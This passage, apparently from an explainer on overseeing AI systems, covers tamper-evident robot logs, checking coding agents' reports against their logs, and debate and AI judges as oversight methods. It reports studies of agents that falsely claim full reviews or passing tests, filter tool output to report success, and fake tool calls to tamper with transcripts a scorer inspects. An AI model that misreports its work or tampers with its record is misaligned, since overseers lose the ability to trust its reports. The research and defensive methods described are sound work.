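Here *r*ₙ is the new reading, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a hash function, which turns data into a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. Changing an old reading changes every later fingerprint. If the company regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a computer that the robot can't access, an inspector can detect the change.

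This doesn't protect a reading before it enters the log. If the robot's software saves a fake echo, the fingerprints will still match. Signed capture adds protection inside the sensor, where a chip signs each reading with a secret key before passing it on. The employee's computer then checks the signature with the matching public key. The robot's software can still block a reading, but it can't alter one without making the signature invalid.

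The sensor should also sign the time and a serial number for each reading. Otherwise, the software could resend yesterday's echo or drop an inconvenient reading unnoticed. Even a valid signature shows only what the sensor measured. If someone holds cardboard in front of the sensor, it will sign a genuine echo from the cardboard.

To check whether the door caused the stop, the employee would also need a protected log from the motor controller.

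These arrangements can need a lot of bandwidth, but the amount depends heavily on the sensor. Ten ultrasonic readings a second, at two bytes each, take up 20 bytes a second. A typical digital signature is 64 bytes long, so signing each reading separately would add far more data than the readings contain. Signing them in batches would avoid most of this extra data.

An uncompressed depth camera produces much more data. At 640 by 480 pixels, with two bytes per pixel and 30 pictures a second, it produces about 147 megabits a second, and twenty robots would produce almost 3 gigabits a second. Compression would reduce this a great deal, but a signature on the original pictures would not match the compressed ones, so the camera would have to compress the pictures before signing them.

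The employee's attention may be a tighter limit than bandwidth. Suppose twenty robots each stop six times an hour. Spending ten seconds on an overlay for each stop would take 20 minutes of every hour. Watching a two-minute replay of each stop would take four hours for every hour the robots run.

The company therefore has to decide when to show each form. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) suggests starting with speech, which can attract attention and give a summary, and using other forms when someone asks for detail. Speech works poorly with several robots, because people can't follow multiple voices at once. The paper also suggests flashing lights or vibration as simpler alerts. The employee could start with an alert, look at the overlay if the stop seemed odd, and open the replay or the full readings only if the overlay left the cause unclear. They should also check some ordinary-looking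 stops at random, since a false message may raise no suspicion.

Privacy gives the company another reason to choose its sensors carefully. An extra camera would record everyone who walks down the corridor, while a door switch or echo distances would reveal much less about them. Write-once logs can also make personal data hard to delete. The company could store the camera images separately and put only their fingerprints in the log. It could then delete an image when required without breaking the chain of fingerprints, but nobody could later use that image to check an explanation.

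## Comparing an agent's report with the record of what it did

The employee supervising the delivery robot has a live camera feed, but people who give tasks to software agents often don't watch them work. A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, do something else for an hour, and come back to a message about the files it edited and the tests it ran. The software that runs the agent usually logs each command and its output. The overseer has to rely on this log instead of direct observation, so the consistency check compares the agent's report with the log.

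### Matching claims to log entries

An overseer can make the comparison in four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that could each be true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, decide which logged action or result should exist if the claim is true.
3. Look for that entry, and check that it concerns the right file, version and time.
4. Mark the claim as supported if the entry exists and covers everything claimed, contradicted if the log is incompatible with it, and unsupported otherwise.

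It helps to finish the second step before opening the log. Someone who starts with the log can easily find an entry that looks relevant and accept it as proof.

Suppose an agent reports: "I updated the date parser and added two tests. I didn't change the settings file. All tests pass."

| Claim | Entry that would support it | What is in the log | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It updated the date parser | An edit to the parser's file | One edit to that file | Supported |
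| It added two tests | Edits that add two tests | An edit that adds one | Contradicted |
| It didn't change the settings file | No edit to the file, and no command that could have changed it | Neither | Supported |
| All tests pass | A run of every test after the last edit, with no failures | Text searches through the test files | Unsupported |

The last row is based on a real session described in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026). The agent reported that all tests passed, but it never ran them. The relevant part of its log contained only twelve actions, in which it read files and searched the text of the tests.

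If an agent reports that the tests pass but the log shows no test run, the claim is "unsupported" rather than contradicted, because the tests might still pass. If the agent had written "I ran all the tests", a complete log with no test run would contradict it. To confirm a claim about an action, the overseer needs a log entry for that action. Confirming an outcome requires an entry for the check of that outcome, and confirming that the agent did not do something requires the whole log. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from agents' reports, 63% concerned actions, 32% outcomes, and 5% things the agent had not done.

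A test run in the log may not be enough to support the agent's report either. If the agent edited the code afterwards, the run tested a different version. The agent may also have discarded part of the output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and it turned out that the tool can print the same line when there are errors.

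### File reviews with unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how accurately agents report the extent of their own work. An overclaim is a report of work that the record shows was not done. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files and write a short brief:

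- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files);
- a decision on whether payments software is ready for release (221 files);
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- a plan for a software team's next work period (519 files).

Twelve models did every task 20 times each, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to hide anything. The researchers confirmed that each set of files would fit in the working memory of all eight proprietary models.

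A file counted as "touched" if a tool showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A single search result from inside the file was enough, but seeing only its name was not. Lines read by a helper agent also counted. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what each of those 774 reports disclosed, using the report and a list of touched and untouched files that software had compiled from the log. It classified 19.6% of the reports as disclosing the gap, 27.5% as omitting it, and 52.8% as falsely claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which together make up 80.4% of the reports, misleading.

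In the most extreme example, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Other misleading reports contained no false statement. A GPT-5.6-terra agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Checking each claim in this report against the log would not reveal the omission. To catch it, the overseer also has to list what the task required and look for each item in the log.

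The models differed both in how often they finished and in what they reported when they didn't:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: left it out | Incomplete runs: falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
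| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of having done a full review, but it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. It would therefore rank first if models were compared only on explicit false claims, even though three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

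The researchers asked the judge for eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent, though it could still make the same mistake eight times. Most of the disagreement was about whether a report had made a false claim or left something out. The judge's task was at least narrow, since it didn't have to work out which files the agent had opened.

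The lenient test probably underestimates how much reading the agents skipped. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol agent touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of their lines and reported that it had read them all. The benchmark counted this as a complete review.

### Unread files and missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%.

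Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the false claim of having read everything doesn't explain why they missed defects. The claim does harm afterwards, because a reader who believes it has no reason to look again. One Claude Opus 5 agent instead reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It had missed one defect, but its reader knew that more checking was needed.

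In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers either required agents to hand parts of the review to helper agents or prohibited it. Requiring helpers reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183. An overseer would be better off requiring helpers, as long as they did not treat a report of full coverage as proof of it.

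The researchers made these reviews demanding by spreading the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates they measured to all work by agents.

### Reports from real coding sessions

To study ordinary work, Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They sampled sessions at random, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the conversation and log up to that point. They call a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. They did not call a claim unfaithful solely because evidence of a test was missing. This sense of the word differs from the faithfulness of an explanation, which concerns the reasons for an action rather than the work done.

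Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of these contained two or more.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims from these cases into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

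| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for silence, though no test had isolated that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported that a new version was running and healthy, based on a health check of the old one |

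In the first example, the agent had merged the changes correctly and 225 tests had passed, but its report also made a false claim about delivery. An overseer who checked only the test results would have accepted the report.

The shares describe errors that users noticed and agents conceded. A developer will probably notice a feature that doesn't work sooner than a wrong count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors in the 162 sampled reports than it does here. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, but some cases took much longer.

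### Automating the comparison

Few developers will compare every report with its log by hand. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and their four categories. It extracts the claims from a report, compares them with the log, and returns a verdict on each with the evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

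| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims detected (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones. The methods differ more in recall on unfaithful claims than in macro-F1, as the baseline missed about 40% of these claims and FaithDetector missed 13%.

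Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occurred because it required too much evidence. One agent reported that installing a package had created a file. The human annotators accepted this because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

The test left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle, which an overseer would still have to deal with. The four categories also may not have caused the improvement, since FaithDetector's instructions were more detailed than the baseline's in other ways. The result justifies using such a checker to select claims for human review, but an alarm rate measured on public projects may differ on a company's private code.

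### Why the published rates differ

Two other studies report lower figures than OverclaimBench, but they count different things. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, so their sessions overlap with the collection that Yang and colleagues sampled. They first applied simple matching rules to the claims, then asked a language model whether the log supported each claim the rules couldn't place. Combining the two steps, they found that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

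They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims and the human reader 36%, and the two agreed 56% of the time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. They suggest the true rate is higher, because the model was lenient, but such poor agreement makes the figure unreliable even as a minimum.

Their measure of what reports leave out is more dependable. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A useful summary has to leave most actions out, so this figure does not measure dishonesty, but someone who reads only the report learns little about how the agent worked. When an agent had departed from its stated plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. An overseer who compares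 the report with the plan could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent followed the plan.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied complaints rather than logs. They used a language model to find 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. Of these, 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misreported their own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported updating it.

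| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | 774 incomplete reviews in a test | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports from real sessions | 37.24% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims marked unsupported, mostly by an unreliable judge | Claims in reports from real sessions | 35.3% |
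| Mittal and colleagues | Failures in which an agent misreported its actions | 6,623 failures that users described online | 10.3% |

Differences in denominator alone can change how these results compare. The rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench is 54.6% when measured against all 1,140 runs. The 37.24% and 35.3% figures are close, but the first is a share of reports and the second is a share of claims. If each claim in a four-claim report independently had a 35.3% chance of being unsupported, 82% of such reports would contain at least one unsupported claim.

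The 10.3% figure is a share of Reddit complaints, and people can complain only about failures they notice. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The users generally expected the more serious kinds to be harder to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. How often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. The 10.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misreport their work.

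### How many claims to check

An overseer with limited time might check a random sample of claims. If a report contains *N* claims, *F* of them false, and the overseer checks *k*, the chance of checking at least one false claim is

1 − C(*N* − *F*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For 20 claims with two false and five checked, this is

1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 0.45.

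| Claims checked out of 20 | Chance of catching at least one, if two are false | Chance of catching it, if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% |
| 14 | 92% | 70% |
| 19 | 100% | 95% |

Small samples work badly for checking a single report but better for judging an agent over time. If 37% of an agent's reports contain an unfaithful claim, an overseer who fully checks five randomly chosen reports has a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. The overseer would soon learn that the agent's reports need checking, but not whether a particular unchecked report is accurate.

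Choosing which claims to check by type can help the overseer catch false ones. Suppose that eight of the 20 claims concern completed work or successful tests, and both false claims are among them. Checking five of those eight at random gives an 89% chance of catching at least one. The overseer should still check a few of the other claims at random, because false claims may also be of less obvious types.

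FaithDetector, an automatic checker, detected 87% of false claims in its test. At that rate, a checker that examines all 20 claims has a 1 − 0.13² ≈ 98% chance of catching at least one of the two false ones, if its misses are independent. FaithDetector also flagged about 2% of faithful claims, which comes to 0.4 false alarms for the 18 true claims. A person would typically have to look at only two or three flagged claims per report. The misses may not be independent, though. If both false claims depend on the same misleading log entry, the checker could accept both.

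### Whether random audits deter false reports

Random checks might also discourage false reports. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) explore this idea in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* with two agents based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A trader agent proposes trades, and a risk manager agent approves or rejects them. With each proposal, the trader sends a short text and a few structured claims, for example that the risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits some proposals at random by comparing the claims with the true state of the simulation.

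Their model gives a condition for deterrence. Let *V* be the trader's gain if the risk manager approves a bad trade, *L* the loss if an audit exposes it, and *p* the probability of exposure. If false and true claims cost the same to write, misreporting doesn't pay when

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* ≤ 0, or equivalently *p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*).

In the incentive tests, the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, so *p* could not exceed 0.30 even if every audit exposed every false claim.

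| Setting | Gain *V* | Loss *L* | Exposure needed to deter | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

By the model's condition, audits at this rate are too rare to deter misreporting in the first two settings. Bad approvals were still rare there, and in the main experiment they stayed below 1% even when the risk manager audited nothing. Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rates to the threat of random checks, but their figures suggest something else was responsible. GPT-4.1 may rarely have misreported in this setting, or it may not have responded to the stated gains and losses as the model assumes.

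The same problem affects their finding that checking one of the four claim types works about as well as checking all four. If only one claim is false, checking one randomly chosen claim in 30% of cases has a 7.5% chance of exposing it. Bad approvals were 0.6% with one check and 1.0% with four, but this doesn't establish that one check is enough to deter an agent that would otherwise cheat.

The experiment gives better evidence for structured claims than for audits. About half the proposals were borderline, meaning within the limits but close to them. The risk manager approved more than 96% of these when the trader sent claims, and at most about 9% when it sent none. Much of this difference arose because the experiment's rules required the risk manager to reject most borderline proposals that came without claims. Bańka and Chudziak also did not test a trader that sent only free text, so they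 could not separate the benefit of the structure from that of the extra information.

Their audits always reveal the truth, and each encounter happens only once. A developer checking a log has no guarantee of finding the truth, may deal with the same agent again, and usually has no penalty to impose. Rejecting a coding agent's work penalizes the agent only if the rejection affects its later training or the developer's future use of it.

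### What the record leaves open

A log records what an agent did and what its tools returned, but the state of the world can differ from both. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally use it. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. The log supports the claim that the test succeeded, but the overseer needed to know whether the plugin would work with the real program.

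The log can also show that an agent opened a file, but not that it examined the contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off the proof if it was sound. In some runs, the model approved the proof, described the faulty step as if it were correct, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The whole file had reached the model, so the log would support a claim to have read it. But logs have no entry for careful checking, and the evidence against that claim was in the proof itself.

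As with the robot's ultrasonic log, the comparison works only if the agent cannot alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls.

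Even with a reliable log, the overseer sometimes has to look at the result directly. In the repository case, the agent's report ended in "Done", the tests passed and the upload succeeded. The user found the mistake by opening the page where the changes should have appeared and seeing the old conflicts still there.

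## Judging claims about a scene the judge cannot see

The user who doubted the agent's "Done" could open the page and check, but the employee can't see clear glass on a camera feed, and someone who has delegated a long review may not have time to read most of the files. Either overseer could ask a second system to challenge the first. In a debate, two systems argue for competing answers, and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, one system argues for an answer, and the judge may question it. A robot explaining its stop to an employee is acting as a consultant.

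*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers treat as something to test in each setting.

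### The pixel experiment

The first test used small pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, which was hidden from the judge. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing one pixel to reveal to the judge, and could not alter any. After four or six pixels, the judge decided which of the two digits fitted them better.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. A search program chose both players' moves and could query the judge while planning, so each side played close to optimally.

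| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not tied to one digit | Honest player wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge had to choose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two in the last column. However, the liar tried all nine false digits and won if any of them convinced the judge, so the honest player had to defeat all nine.

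Making the liar name a digit first had a large effect. Without this rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and it could change which one it aimed for in response to the honest player's pixels. An overseer can apply the same rule by asking each system for a specific answer before the argument begins.

The successful lies were mostly about eights and nines, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. This rule prevented an honest player from refuting the 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 has a stroke. The employee's ultrasonic log can provide this kind of evidence when it shows that no echo came back.

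The experiment shows that the honest player usually wins this game when both sides play well. Because the researchers assigned the roles in advance, the result does not show that systems trained on debates become honest.

### Why revealed observations constrain a liar

Let *x* be the hidden picture and *R* the set of positions that the players have revealed. The pictures that remain possible are

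*C*(*R*) = { *z* : *z*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for every position *i* in *R* }.

The true picture always matches the revealed pixels, because they all come from it. Revealing another pixel can therefore rule out false pictures but never the true one. A liar can mislead the judge only by choosing pixels that also fit the false digit, and the honest player can respond by revealing one that doesn't.

An argument has no such limit, because a judge who believes the false statement "the upper loop is closed" may rule out the true picture. In terms of the redundancy bound, a revealed pixel is a reading from a channel. The liar can choose where to take the reading but cannot change its value, whereas the liar controls the entire content of an argument.

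The possibility of revealing an observation can be enough for a judge to assess claims about a scene the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice, who is honest, says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. If Bob claims that it is, she can reveal a pixel there and show that he is wrong. The judge also has reason to believe Alice's descriptions of many pixels she doesn't reveal, because Bob would use his one pixel to expose a false description. The researchers played this game only informally, and report that the honest player usually won.

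Debate fails if nobody can reveal the disputed fact. For example, two systems can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the judge will never see the coin. Suppose two diagnostic programs dispute why the delivery robot stopped. One blames a glass door and the other a planner fault, and each can reveal signed, time-stamped readings from the ultrasonic sensor. The second program might reveal a reading from a minute earlier that shows no echo, when the robot was in another corridor. The first can answer with the reading from the moment the robot stopped. That would settle whether something returned an echo, but without a planner log, a planner fault would remain possible.

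### Quotations from a hidden text

Language models can play a similar game with quotations instead of pixels. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), two debaters received an article and a question with two possible answers. The judge couldn't read the article, but a tool showed whether each quoted passage appeared in it. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either that model or one of three weaker ones.

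Judges were more accurate when they saw a debate than when they answered without the article, except for the weakest judge, which gained nothing. Giving the judge the whole article worked better than either. An overseer who can obtain the evidence and has time to read it should therefore read it first.

In mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate still beat consultancy but offered little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself on text questions of this kind, debate made it less accurate. These models are now far behind the leading ones, so the experiment is better evidence about when debate can help than about how well it would work today.

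Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In a second comparison, they looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In the corresponding debates, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones. Since the consultant was right on 88% of the questions about hidden articles, the judge was more accurate overall with the consultant than with the debate. An overseer who mainly wants to catch rare mistakes might still prefer debate.

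Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether debate still helps a judge after the debaters have been trained. They trained a small model to win debates about short stories that the judge knew only through verified quotations. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the training never used the correct answers. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

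They also showed the judge speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant. Much of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from hearing a case for both answers, not from the rebuttals. Even an independent second explanation of the stop could help the employee.

A verified quotation can still support a bad argument. Arnesen and colleagues reproduce a debate about why a family in a story is travelling through space. One debater quotes a character's hope of having many babies as proof that they are missionaries, while the other quotes a grandfather's boast about a fortune as proof that they want money. Both quotations are genuine, but neither establishes the family's motive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has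 lied.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system for detecting scam videos in which a prosecution and a defence argue about the same video. A checker verifies their citations before a judge considers the arguments. The judge must still assess whether the cited material supports the conclusion. This judge can also consult the original video.

### Sighted debaters and a blind judge

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) studied debate without the protection that pixels and verified quotations provide. Models that could see a picture debated a question about it before a judge, a language model that couldn't see it. The judge received the question, each debater's description of the picture, and two rounds of argument, and nothing checked the descriptions against the picture.

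Each debater defended only the answer it had given, so debates took place only where two models disagreed. The four debaters were open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The questions ranged from simple perception to college-level subjects. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Sighted model | Alone | Blind judge with this model as consultant | Blind judge after its debates |
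|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debates involving the weakest model produced the largest gain, partly because they gave the judge access to a better model's answer. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, debate was 5.5 points better than the model alone and only 0.6 points better than consultancy. When one debater was much stronger than the other, debate could do worse than the stronger model alone.

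Although the judge was blind, it had 32 billion parameters and came from a family of models built for reasoning, so it may have solved some of the mathematical and scientific questions from the descriptions better than the debaters could. This fits Adhikari and Lapata's finding that the judge added considerable value on the college-level questions.

The method also doesn't expose mistakes that both debaters make. If both models overlook the glass door, they agree that the corridor is clear and no debate takes place. A second debater with different sensors or training would therefore help more than a copy of the first, which would tend to miss the same things.

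### Human and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people with language models as judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as quantum computers or images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. The judges answered once before the debate and once after.

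The study involved 507 people across five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion, and none were experts in the topics. The table gives results for people and for some of the models, which in this case judged without being told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
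| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People improved after debates but not after consultancy. They were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

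After reading a debate, 61.3% of the people who judged alone or before a group discussion were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right. An overseer could accept confident judgments and send the rest for further checking. Combining judgments also improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped people who had read a debate and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

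The contrast in the paper's title could mislead, since most of the model judges ended up more accurate than the people, probably because they knew many of the facts from their training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They also told some models to hold a false general belief about the topic and others a true one. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. The instructions may have conflicted, since they asked a judge to keep to an assigned perspective but revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

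None of these judges had to assess claims about a scene they couldn't see. They lacked knowledge that they could have looked up, and the debaters had no private source to quote from. The human result is therefore encouraging about arguments alone, but it provides little evidence about whether the employee could settle a dispute over an echo.

### Judges that have the picture but may not use it

Giving a judge the evidence may not affect its verdict. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question about a picture, and measured how often each model agreed with human judges with and without the picture. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.5% of the time when it had the picture and 65.5% when it didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%.

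The judges tended to choose the answer that added more facts, explanations or examples beyond a minimal reply. One question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the picture didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the picture didn't show the name.

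Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias and measure it as

accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one − accuracy when it is the less informative one.

The difference was 59.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The less informative answer was better in only 32% of the benchmark's cases, so a judge that ignored every picture and always chose the more informative answer would have scored about 68%, slightly more than either model. GPT-4o's bias and overall score together imply an accuracy of roughly 85% when the more informative answer was better and 26% when it was worse.

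GPT-4o's bias fell only to 44.6 points when the researchers made the answers equally long, so a preference for length does not fully explain it. The researchers then had the judge correct the candidate answers against the picture before comparing the originals with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

The measure is limited because GPT-4o itself decided which answers were more informative, the human choices counted as correct by definition, and the judges in these figures are older models. Still, the bias would matter to a company that used a model to supervise its robots. The model could choose "A closed glass door with a steel frame is 1.2 metres ahead" over "I don't know why I stopped" even if the second message were the honest one. People who rely on detailed explanations can make a similar mistake.

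### Not looking and not being able to see

An auditor could test whether a judge uses a picture by changing the picture and checking whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that this test can wrongly fail a judge that does look at the picture. Their procedure starts with a correct account of a picture and a copy of that account altered to include one false visual claim. The auditor then edits the picture so that the false claim becomes true. A judge that uses the picture should reject the altered account before the edit and accept it afterwards.

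They define two measures. The Verdict Grounding Score is

VGS = Pr(verdict changes after the edit) − Pr(verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding).

A harmless re-encoding saves the picture again without changing what it shows, so the second term removes changes that have nothing to do with the content. The other measure, GEDR, uses only the original picture:

GEDR = Pr(judge scores the correct account above the false one).

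A low VGS could mean either that the judge ignores the picture or that it bases its verdict on a reading of the picture that doesn't reflect the edit. The second can happen if the edited detail is too faint, or if the judge registers it but gives more weight to what such pictures usually show. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound.

Suppose a delivery robot reports that it stopped because it had reached room 219, but the sign in the camera picture reads 214. An auditor has 100 cases like this and edits each sign to match the false report. Three imaginary judges get these results:

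| Judge | Verdict changes after edit | Verdict changes after re-encoding | VGS | GEDR | Reads the original sign when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks when judging | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Looks, but misses most edits | 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Looks, but cannot read the signs | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

The first and third judges have only the wording to go on, so they prefer the correct report half the time. The second judge's VGS is almost as low as theirs, but its GEDR shows that it reads the original signs. Under the paper's assumptions, GEDR equals the share of original details that a judge reads correctly, and the share it loses after editing is

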